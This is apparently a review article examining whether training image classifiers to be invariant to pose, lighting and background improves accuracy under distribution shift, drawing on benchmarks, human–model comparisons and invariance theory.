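# Does making image classifiers invariant to pose, lighting and background improve generalisation to new conditions?

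## Nuisance factors, invariance and the claim in question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "bus". Developers train it on a large set of labelled photographs, adjusting its parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. Its accuracy often drops when a familiar object appears in a pose, lighting or background that was rare in those photographs. A common proposal is to make the classifier invariant to these factors, so that its answer stays the same when only they change. Researchers disagree about whether this improves accuracy under new conditions, partly because they mean different things by invariance and have different new conditions in mind.

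### What counts as a nuisance

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, treat any deformation that leaves an image's true label unchanged as a nuisance. They list geometric distortions, changes in lighting, and occlusions, where something blocks part of the object. Background and pose, the object's orientation relative to the camera, also belong in this category. Such changes can outweigh the differences between classes. *CouCE* (2026), a paper on image retrieval, describes a photograph of a curled-up cat that scored highest against class templates dominated by other curled-up animals, including dogs.

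*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance more strictly, as something that affects the image but is statistically independent of the label, so knowing it would not help anyone guess the class. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (2019) also uses "nuisance" only for factors that are independent of the label, and calls a factor that is correlated with the label a "biasing factor".

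Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cars and buses, and 90% of the cars face the camera while 90% of the buses show their side. Turning a bus does not make it a car, so pose is a nuisance factor in the wide sense. But pose alone is enough to guess the label correctly 90% of the time, so in the narrow vocabulary it is a biasing factor. Most of the difficulty in generalising to new conditions comes from factors of this kind, so "nuisance factor" has the wide sense from here on.

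### Invariant predictions and invariant representations

A classifier f gives the answer f(x) for an image x. If T is a change that affects only the nuisance factor, the prediction is invariant when f(T(x)) = f(x). A few lines of code can compute T if it shifts the brightness or rotates the flat picture. Pose is harder because a photograph of the front of a bus does not contain the pixels of its side. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), a study of text classifiers, defines invariance without T. It uses X(z) for the input one would have observed had the nuisance taken the value z and all else stayed the same, and calls f invariant when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values. Ordinary photo collections seldom contain both members of such a pair, but turntable collections do, such as the toy vehicles photographed from six directions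 that were used in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020).

Invariance alone does not make a classifier accurate. One that labels every image "car" is perfectly invariant, but it is correct on only half of the training set above.

The second notion is invariance of the network's internal representation. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, r(x), and its last layer computes the label from them. The representation is invariant when r(x) ⟂ z, meaning that r(x) is statistically independent of the nuisance z, so knowing r(x) doesn't help predict a nuisance such as pose. This is normally a stronger requirement than invariant predictions, because a network whose r(x) encodes both shape and pose still gives invariant predictions if the last layer puts zero weight on pose.

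Other methods require independence given the label, r(x) ⟂ z | y. Among images of cars alone, r(x) must carry no information about pose, and the same applies among images of buses. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) states the same two independence conditions for environments, which are datasets each collected under one set of circumstances. It interprets the conditional version as allowing features to depend on the environment as long as they are redundant with the label.

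On the car-and-bus data, a perfect classifier answers "car" for 90% of front views and 10% of side views, matching the true proportions. Its output satisfies the conditional version of invariance but violates the unconditional one. Enforcing the unconditional version, r(x) ⟂ z, would make the classifier answer "car" for the same share q of front and side views. Its error rate would then be at least |0.9 − q| on front views and |q − 0.1| on side views. These average at least 40%, so its accuracy could not exceed 60%.

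The unconditional version can also be too weak. If poses are balanced, a classifier that gets every front view right and every side view wrong gives answers that are independent of pose, even though each answer flips when the object turns from front to side.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the causal structure of the data determines which condition an invariant predictor will satisfy. If the label causes the input, the prediction is independent of the nuisance factor given the label, f(x) ⟂ z | y. If the input causes the label, and the label and nuisance factor are related only through a common cause, the prediction is independent of the nuisance factor without conditioning on the label, f(x) ⟂ z. Satisfying the relevant condition is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it, and enforcing the wrong one may discard more information than the task requires. Object recognition seems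 to fall under the first case, because the object in front of the camera affects how the photograph looks, although one could object that annotators choose the label by looking at the photograph.

### Three kinds of shift

Test images are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training images. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) split the joint distribution into p(y, z), how often each class y occurs with each nuisance value z, and p(x | y, z), the distribution of images x given that class and nuisance value. They assume that p(x | y, z) stays fixed, so only p(y, z) can change. It can change in three ways that people often lump together.

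A nuisance value z may be new, meaning that p(z) was zero in training but is positive at test. This happens, for example, when a classifier trained on street photographs is tested on vehicles filmed from a drone.

A condition may be new only because it is an unseen combination of familiar factors. Madan and colleagues ask whether a network that has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first model from the side. They leave some combinations of class and viewpoint out of training, but still include every class and every viewpoint.

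Alternatively, the correlation between nuisance and label may change while every class-pose combination still occurs. In this case p(y | z) changes, but the test data contain no combination that was absent from training.

The terms used in the literature do not match these distinctions exactly. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates "diversity shift", where the sets of possible values differ, from "correlation shift", where the values are the same but their frequencies differ. Missing combinations do not fit clearly into either category. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a spurious correlation with a training set of only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, which also lacks six of the nine colour-shape combinations. Real datasets mix the types further. Jeon and colleagues note that in iWildCam, a set of wildlife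 photographs, the test images come from new camera locations and the number of pictures per species is very uneven.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested how well networks infer the factors behind an image, measured by R², the share of variance explained. On one dataset, a convolutional network's score depended on how the test images differed from the training images. It scored 99.8% on a random split, 34.7% on unseen combinations of training values, 26.3% on unseen values between the training values and 18.3% on values beyond them.

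### Cars and buses under each shift

We can compare two rules on the car-and-bus data. One labels every front view a car and every side view a bus. The other uses shape and is right for 80% of the images in every combination of class and pose seen in training.

| Test images | Pose rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced: each class half front, half side | 50% | 80% |
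| Flipped: 10% of cars from the front, 10% of buses from the side | 10% | 80% |
| Buses from the front, if training had none | 0% | 80%, if the shape cues carry over |
| Both classes from above | no answer | unknown |

In the first three rows, if a share p of cars face the camera and the same share of buses show their side, the pose rule scores p. The shape rule is the better choice when p is below 0.8.

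Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the f that minimises the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalises wrong answers. Here it picks the pose rule over the shape rule because the pose rule makes half as many training errors. Giving the classifier both cues does not change this. If the cues err independently within each class, the odds of car against bus for a front view with a bus-like shape are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4. The best decision on the training distribution is therefore always the class that pose indicates, and shape changes only the confidence, which is 69% when the cues disagree and 97% when they agree. A classifier that makes the best decision on every training image is 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate on the flipped data.

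*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes the general point that ERM exploits every correlation in the pooled data and cannot tell robust features from the rest. It goes on to call a collapse at test time inevitable, which is too strong, since the pose rule would improve if p rose to 0.95. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to the flipped case. A colour cue agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p at test. At p = 0.98 the trained model's test accuracy had fallen to 14%, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85% throughout. (A pure colour rule would have scored 2%, so the model was still drawing on shape to some extent.)

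This arithmetic depends on shape being the less reliable cue. In real photographs, a vehicle's shape almost always identifies its class, and a model that perfectly minimised the loss would use it. Networks may still rely on pose because it is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found, on synthetic data, that networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when the complex features predicted the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the learner. It found that nonlinear models were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and that the bias increased with depth.

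LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse how this happens in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent. The true label depends on two inputs jointly, and a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The weight on this third input grows exponentially. Once the network uses it to classify the majority of examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further updates, and the true signal stays suppressed. Their simulation used a 90% correlation, as in the car-and-bus data. The theorem covers a more extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant correlation, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true signal without forgetting the shortcut.

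When only the correlation between pose and label changes, the training set already contains the images needed to correct for it, namely the 10% of cars seen from the side and the 10% of buses seen from the front. If each of those images is weighted nine times as heavily, pose no longer predicts the label, and the shape rule is 80% accurate, compared with 50% for the pose rule. Reweighting cannot help with views from above, because the training set has none. The shape rule may also depend on grilles, doors and rows of windows that are not visible from above, and learning to treat front and side views alike does not determine how a classifier will treat a view from above. For this shift to unseen values, Wiles and colleagues' definition requires at least two values of the nuisance factor in training, from which a model might learn to ignore the factor altogether.

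### When a correlation is spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal and arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be useful. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other fairly well. They examined 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common criterion, in 44% of the papers, was whether the correlation generalises to unseen data. Others were relevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and whether a human would use the correlation (18%).

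For generalisation to new conditions, a link between a feature and the label is spurious if it holds in training and may change at test. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) formalise this in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* with a family of distributions p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | z, y), whose members D differ only in the middle term. That term is fixed in any single training set, so you cannot tell from it which links will change without a second dataset or someone who knows how the images were produced. Puli and colleagues also show that the best model for one member can do worse on another than a model that ignores the image, as the pose rule does when it scores 10% on a two-way choice.

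Veitch and colleagues explain that such links can come from a common cause or from selection. If the cars come from dealers' advertisements and the buses from snapshots taken on the pavement, selection alone would produce the 90% figures. Whether the correlation is spurious still depends on where the classifier will be used. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation holds in every conceivable test distribution, and that authors rarely specify which distributions they mean. If a fixed roadside camera will always photograph cars head-on and buses side-on, pose is good evidence of which vehicle is in the image.

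### The claim, and four views of it

The claim is that training a classifier so that its predictions or its representation do not vary with pose, lighting or background makes it more accurate than ordinary training on the same images, when the test images have a different mix of those factors from the training set. In the example, switching from the pose rule to the shape rule raises accuracy by 70 points on the flipped data and 30 on the balanced data, lowers it by 10 on data like the training set, and does not guarantee a gain on views from above. Some methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, include the invariance requirement in the training loss. Others pursue invariance by adding altered copies of the images (data augmentation), in which case a gain in accuracy may come mostly from the extra variety rather than the invariance.

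Achille and Soatto argue for removing nuisance information from the representation, because a classifier cannot overfit to a pose that its representation does not contain. Puli and colleagues' method, NuRD, instead targets the correlation between nuisance and label by training as though the two were independent. Madan and colleagues, and later Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, focus on the training data and find that networks handle unseen combinations better when trained on more varied ones. Sceptics argue that too much invariance does harm, because pose, lighting and background sometimes carry real evidence about the label. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) also warns that representations matched too closely across the training environments can fail in a new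 one.

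## How much accuracy falls when pose, lighting and background change

Measured losses in accuracy range from less than one percentage point to about eighty, depending on which factor changes, how far it changes and how researchers choose the test images. Some of the largest losses come from tests in which researchers searched for hard cases or included poses few people would photograph. Many of the networks tested were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

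### The first measurements, 2016 to 2019

Fawzi and Frossard wanted a score that would work for any nuisance a computer can simulate. They start with a probability distribution p(θ) over distortions θ, in which small distortions are more likely than large ones. For an image x with true label ℓ, they average the probability that the classifier assigns to ℓ over random distortions:

μ(x) = E[ p(ℓ | T_θ x) ], where θ follows p(θ).

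The mean of μ(x) over many images is the robustness score, which lies between 0 and 1.

High average accuracy can hide bad failures, so they also searched for distortions that are both likely and confusing. The search samples distortions in proportion to p(θ) × (1 − p(ℓ | T_θ x)), using a random walk called the Metropolis algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small random change to the current distortion. It always accepts a change that raises this product, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old. Most of the sampled distortions are therefore plausible ones that the classifier gets wrong.

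On handwritten digits, the most robust network scored 0.96 under mild stretching, turning and shifting, but the search still found fairly small changes that made it misclassify a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not predict robustness well. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, cut one network's test error from 1.16% to 0.68% but raised its robustness to severe distortions only from 0.36 to 0.37.

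Fawzi and Frossard measured four ImageNet networks' confidence in the right label, rather than their accuracy, on smoothly warped photographs. The averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.68. They give no score for the unwarped photographs, so we can't tell how much the warping lowered confidence. Some of the errors make sense to a person, such as labelling a warped white wolf an Arctic fox or a Samoyed, but others don't, such as labelling a lampshade a sea slug or a necklace.

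Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) varied pose in *Strike (with) a Pose* by rendering 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects, each on a plain background. They could turn each object in any direction without changing its shape or surface. Inception-v3, which has 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83.23% of familiar upright views. When they rotated and positioned the objects randomly, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

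That figure covers the whole space of poses, most of which would never appear to a road camera. It also reflects distance as well as rotation, because some of the random positions were far from the camera and the correct answers mostly came from the nearer ones. Other results in the paper show that rotation matters on its own. Accuracy was much higher for ball-like objects, which look similar from every side. When Alcorn and colleagues randomly changed one angle of poses that the network had classified correctly, the median failure rate was 69% for yaw (turning about the vertical axis), 83% for pitch and 81% for roll.

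In the median case, a change in pitch of about 8° was enough to cause an error. But the starting poses came from the random draws, so many of them may have been at the edge of the small range of poses that the network classifies correctly. The result therefore doesn't establish that tilting an ordinary front view by 8° usually causes an error.

Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random poses under bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between two settings was 2.29 points. This is little evidence about the effect of lighting by itself, because accuracy was around 3% and could barely fall further.

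Adding the misclassified poses to the training set of AlexNet, an older network, helped it recognise those objects in new poses, but helped much less with other objects from the same classes. Its median error on new poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

One explanation for such failures is that people usually photograph things from only a few angles. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a library of 3D objects and adopts Alcorn and colleagues' random-orientation test, points out that hardly anyone would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it.

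Accuracy also falls on real photographs. ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories. Paid online workers took the photographs, varying the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) puts the drop in accuracy relative to ImageNet at about 40–45%. ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning models on it, which should keep it useful as a test of new conditions.

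The reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes rather than crops of the individual objects, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from uncertainty about which object to name. Rotation, viewpoint and background also vary together in ObjectNet, so the drop can't be divided among them. OOD-CV, a later benchmark of real photographs, was designed to separate individual factors. The tests with rendered objects can't show how much each factor contributes, because Alcorn and colleagues deliberately left the background plain.

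### Unusual poses since 2022

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 more recent networks on rendered objects. Accuracy was on average 29.5% lower for objects in unusual poses than for the same objects upright. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5%, and networks trained on very large datasets did substantially better than the rest. Every network did worse when the objects' size changed as well as their rotation, so the varying distances in Alcorn and colleagues' test probably account for some of the much larger loss they found. A study by Ibrahim and colleagues with seven million images also found substantial losses for unusual poses.

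Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each upright and in an unusual pose that EfficientNet had classified correctly. All but six also appeared in an unusual pose that EfficientNet had misclassified. The six had no such pose because EfficientNet made no errors on them in 180 random rotations. People and networks chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

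Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. A burst of coloured noise, meant to interrupt further visual processing, followed each image. The participants later saw the same images with no time limit.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
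| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The networks scored 67.1%, which is what a viewer would score by recognising about a third of the objects and guessing the rest. When Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects only 10° from upright, the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100%, so artificial images and small tilts don't explain the lower score.

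The choice of poses made the gap between people and networks look larger. EfficientNet had failed on almost half of the unusual poses, but it fails on only 14.5% of random poses. The other networks averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these two scores by how often each kind occurs among random poses raises the networks' average to roughly 76%. A substantial gap remains even on the easier poses that EfficientNet got right, where people were nearly perfect and the best of the five networks reached 82%.

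When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues compared the mistakes using error consistency, κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from each viewer's accuracy. The networks' errors matched each other more closely than they matched people's. For example, the networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people mostly recognised it. People had difficulty recognising jellyfish at this speed, though the networks did not.

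Ollikka and colleagues infer that networks rely on details and people on overall structure. They base this on a few examples and acknowledge that a proper test would vary texture and structure independently. They also suggest that people use the extra viewing time for processing that a network with a fixed number of steps cannot do.

The last five rows of the table are vision-language models, which process text as well as images. Their scores on unusual poses range from near-human to below chance. Scores below 50% were possible because any answer other than the two names offered counted as wrong. Gemini's result shows that a neural network can handle these poses, although nobody outside Google knows exactly what data it was trained on. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that such models may use the two names to reconsider the image. But GPT-4o and the Claude models received the same names, so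 this can't fully explain Gemini's result. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

### Foundation models and unstable views

A vision foundation model produces representations of images, called features, that developers can reuse for many tasks. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues examined nine such models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024). For each view of an object, they measured how much the features changed when the camera moved slightly. They called a view unstable if its average change was among the largest 3%.

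They then used a clustering algorithm to split the unstable views into two groups. In "accidental" views, the camera angle hides the object's shape, as when a painting appears edge-on. They called the other views out-of-distribution because they assumed such views were rare in training. For instance, a model can mistake a mattress seen from the front for a closed laptop.

To measure the effect on recognition, they trained a single layer to predict an object's category from each model's features. On rendered household products, DINOv2's accuracy was 95.3% for stable views, 76.4% for out-of-distribution views and 72.2% for accidental ones. On frames from videos of real objects, its accuracy fell from 98.9% for stable views to 84.0% for out-of-distribution views. In the same comparison, SigLIP's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.1%, but it dropped to 81.2% for accidental views.

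These losses were measured on views selected for being unstable. If 3% of views are unstable and accuracy on them is 20 points lower, accuracy over all views falls by only about 0.6 points. Each model had its own set of unstable views. The overlap between two models' out-of-distribution sets, measured as the number of views in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.12. SigLIP and DINOv2 were therefore tested largely on different images, so ranking them on these scores is risky.

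An accidental view, such as a painting seen edge-on, may not contain enough information to identify the object, in which case even perfect invariance to viewpoint would not help. The out-of-distribution views from the videos also include blurred frames, so not all of the loss in accuracy comes from viewpoint. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used cameras that circled objects, mostly in their normal positions, which makes this a milder test than Alcorn and colleagues' random rotations.

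### Lighting, image edits and gradual change

Accuracy falls much less when the object stays put and only the brightness of the picture changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, 2026) applied nine common edits to images, including changes in brightness and contrast, compression, noise and several kinds of blur, and measured the effect on six CLIP and DINOv2 models. For the most accurate model of each family, they also measured classification accuracy on ImageNet, averaging over a range of strengths for each edit.

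| ImageNet test images | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast changed | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Brightness changed | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

CLIP assigned each image to the category whose written name matched it best, without training on labelled examples, while DINOv2 used an extra layer trained for classification. The difference between the columns therefore reflects the method as well as the model. Brightness changes lowered accuracy more on photographs of food, by 3.6 points for CLIP and 3.3 for DINOv2. Simulated frost lowered it by 12.7 and 9.1 points, respectively.

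Liu and colleagues describe the models as generally non-robust, largely because of how far the features move when they edit an image. One of their measures is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the features of all edited versions of an image, which would be zero if the features were completely invariant to the edit. No model has a radius of zero, and accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows. However, changing the contrast lowers DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points even though it alters the features, so most of the model's predictions stay the same.

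The effect of model size on stability differed between model families. The features of larger CLIP models generally changed more under these edits, while those of larger DINOv2 models changed less. The test is recent, but the models are older, with CLIP dating from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023. Editing brightness also doesn't reproduce a real change of lighting, because it adjusts a finished photograph, whereas moving a lamp shifts the shadows and highlights across an object.

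Averaging accuracy over different strengths of a nuisance can also hide the point at which a classifier starts to fail. To address this, *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images from text descriptions, to make images in which a nuisance grows gradually stronger. It evaluates more than 40 ImageNet classifiers. The benchmark was partly motivated by an earlier finding from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of simple image corruptions, that a classifier with lower overall accuracy may still lose accuracy more gradually.

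Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% as fog thickens and another's falls from 70% to 60%. The first is better in light fog and the second in dense fog, so a test at a single density could favour either. Researchers can generate images at several fog densities instead of waiting for the weather. But if the generator alters the object as well as its surroundings, some of the apparent classifier errors will be errors in the test images.

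### Recognising an object and reasoning about its rotation

Tests of newer vision-language models have found severe failures involving rotation and viewpoint, but some of these tests measure an ability other than object recognition. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an image and asked what someone would see or read after turning it upside down. They also showed each model the rotated image directly, which let them separate recognition from prediction.

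Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly read 99.4% of pictures of short character strings, whether original or rotated. When asked to predict the rotated string from the original, it was right 0.3% of the time, and the best of the nine models was right 6.1% of the time. The gap between reading and predicting remained when Wang and colleagues supplied the strings as text instead of pictures, so poor vision can't be the only cause. For models that read both versions well, the difficulty was working out the result of the rotation.

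The near-perfect reading of rotated strings does not show that these models can read ordinary text upside down, because Wang and colleagues used only characters that have a valid reading after rotation, as a 6 becomes a 9. They also tested 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning may change when inverted. Qwen3.5-VL-9B scored 73.5% on the originals, 57.4% on the rotated versions and 25.0% on predictions. Since turning these pictures can change the correct answer, a model that ignored orientation altogether would do badly on them.

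A change of camera position can also disrupt reasoning about a scene. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, showed models a robot carrying out a task, then a single image from partway through, and asked how much of the task was complete. GPT-5's average error, on a normalised scale, was 14.6 when the image came from the same camera as the demonstration and 20.5 when it came from a different one. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the error rose from 16.8 to 30.9. InternVL3.5-38B wrongly classed the question as unanswerable in 0.5% of cases with the same camera and 51.3% with a different one.

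A model could recognise the robot and every object in both views and still make these errors, because it also has to work out how the two views correspond. We therefore can't infer from GPT-5's result whether it would recognise Ollikka and colleagues' stretcher. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model specifically to estimate progress. Training reduced its error from 29.2 to 10.3 with the same view and from 33.4 to 15.2 with a different one, but the difference in error between the two did not shrink.

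## The case for removing nuisance information

The basic argument for removal is that a nuisance factor cannot mislead a classifier that has no information about it. The support for this argument depends on the factor. For changes that a program can compute exactly, such as rotating a flat picture, theorems give the size of the benefit. For lighting and pose, researchers instead train networks to discard the factor, and much of the early evidence comes from small datasets.

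### Averaging over a symmetry

Suppose rotating a picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees never changes its correct label. Together with leaving the picture unchanged, these rotations form a group, meaning that the set contains the reverse of each member and the result of doing any two in succession. The original picture and its three rotated versions make up its orbit. They share one label, so a learner that uses this symmetry gets four labelled examples from each labelled picture.

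You can make any predictor f invariant by averaging its outputs over the orbit:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over the transformations g in the group G.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, work out how this changes the expected squared error. They assume that the group leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so that all four orientations are equally common. They also assume that the correct output is Y = f*(x) + ξ, where f* is invariant and ξ is noise with mean zero, independent of the image. Write f = f̄ + f⊥, where f⊥ is the part that averaging removes. Over any orbit, f⊥ averages to zero while f* − f̄ stays constant, so their product also averages to zero and drops out when one expands the square. This leaves

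E[(Y − f(x))²] − E[(Y − f̄(x))²] = E[f⊥(x)²].

The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging cannot raise the expected squared error, and it lowers the error of any predictor that is not already invariant.

For the smaller group that contains only mirror reflection, a predictor might output 0.9 for a photograph and 0.5 for its mirror image, when the correct output for both is 1. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged predictor outputs 0.7 for both images, with a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance between each original output and their average.

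Averaging is guaranteed to reduce the error or leave it unchanged if the new conditions contain every orientation equally often. If 90% of the test images have the first orientation instead, averaging raises the error from 0.034 to 0.09. The training images can be unbalanced, because the formula applies to any f.

A lower squared error does not guarantee more correct labels. Suppose the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1, the correct output is again 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as "yes". Averaging reduces the squared error from 0.485 to about 0.42, but both outputs become 0.35, so the classifier now mislabels both images instead of one.

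For linear models, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the gain exactly. They fit d weights to n examples by least squares, with normally distributed inputs, noise of variance σ² and a correct function that is itself linear and invariant. When n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected error by

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A counts the independent directions in the space of weights that averaging eliminates. If the order of the inputs is irrelevant, all weights must be equal and dim A = d − 1. If only the sign of one input is irrelevant, dim A = 1. With 100 inputs and 201 examples, the gains are 0.99σ² and 0.01σ². With 1,101 examples, they shrink to 0.099σ² and 0.001σ². A symmetry therefore helps most when it excludes many wrong answers and examples are scarce.

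Elesedy and Zaidi point out that earlier theory mostly gave upper bounds on error, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds invariant predictors on its own. Their linear result rules this out for least squares. For a deep network, the gain from averaging over a symmetry is E[f⊥(x)²], which is close to zero if the network has already learned that symmetry. DINOv2 lost only 0.2 points of ImageNet accuracy when the contrast changed, so it would gain little from averaging over contrast.

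Developers already use a version of this averaging when they classify several altered copies of a test image and average the outputs. If they draw the alterations at random from the whole group, the average estimates f̄.

### Guarantees for transformed distributions

A direct treatment of distribution shift comes from Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*. They start with a training distribution D and a known collection of transformations that preserve labels. Applying a transformation T to every image gives a new test distribution, T(D), on which a classifier h has the error

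err(h, T(D)) = Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y].

The goal is to find a classifier whose worst error over all the transformations is within ε of the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the chosen class H can achieve. The transformations need not form a group, so they can include irreversible ones such as masking part of an image.

Their basic rule is to apply every transformation to the training images, measure each classifier's error on each transformed set, and choose the classifier whose largest error is smallest. They prove that this succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of training examples is on the order of

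(V + log(1/δ)) / ε².

V is the VC dimension of the class of all rules of the form "apply T, then h". The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and equals the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

With k transformations, V is at most on the order of H's VC dimension plus log k, so going from 10 transformations to 1,000 only triples the logarithmic term. If the k test conditions were unrelated and someone had to collect photographs from each, the number of photographs would grow in proportion to k. Fewer are needed here for the same reason as in the orbit argument, which is that one photograph and k known transformations yield k examples. Montasser and colleagues attribute the reduction to this extra information rather than to a better learning method.

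For linear transformations of the pixel values, such as rotations, shifts and masks, V is at most the VC dimension of H. If a classifier begins by multiplying the image by a matrix W, transforming the image first is the same as replacing W with another matrix, WT, and H already contains the classifier that uses WT. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the classifiers this covers. But a convolutional layer allows only certain patterns in W, and WT may break the pattern, so the result doesn't obviously apply to these networks. Montasser and colleagues also construct cases in which H has a VC dimension of 1 and V is arbitrarily large, and prove that any method restricted to choosing from H then needs on the order of V examples.

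The theory partly supports data augmentation. If some classifier in H makes no errors under any transformation, ordinary training on all the transformed copies is enough. If none does, ordinary training minimises the average error over transformations and may leave a very high error on one of them. For that case, Montasser and colleagues start with equal weights on the transformations, train a classifier, put more weight on the transformations where it makes the most errors, and train again. With k transformations, they repeat this for 8 ln k / ε² rounds, then make each prediction with a classifier picked at random from all the rounds. For 100 transformations and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,700 rounds.

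Including a transformation that no classifier handles well can make the guarantee worthless. In one of their examples, one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst error of 49%, so the basic rule may return either. When the relevant transformations are unclear, they recommend choosing the classifier that has a low error under as many as possible.

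These results concern how many examples suffice in principle. A deep network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters, often many millions, so the formula can require more photographs than ImageNet contains. Montasser and colleagues' only experiment uses strings of plus and minus ones rather than images. The strings are uniformly distributed, and reordering their entries leaves that distribution unchanged, so the experiment does not test accuracy under a shift.

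### Removing a factor from a learned representation

Neither theorem applies to a bus turning round, because the new view isn't a function of the old photograph. Researchers can still record which way each training bus faces and train a network to produce a representation r(x) that doesn't contain this information.

If such training achieved r(x) ⟂ z | y, the benefit would be easy to prove. Among cars, the representation would have the same distribution in every pose, so a last layer that uses only r(x) would be equally accurate on cars from the front and cars from the side:

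Pr(correct | y, z) = Pr(correct | y).

Accuracy on each class would then stay the same whatever the mix of poses in the test set, even if the correlation between pose and label reversed. This applies to every pose for which the independence holds. For a pose absent from training, the hope is that a network that has learned to discard information about some poses will do the same for the new one.

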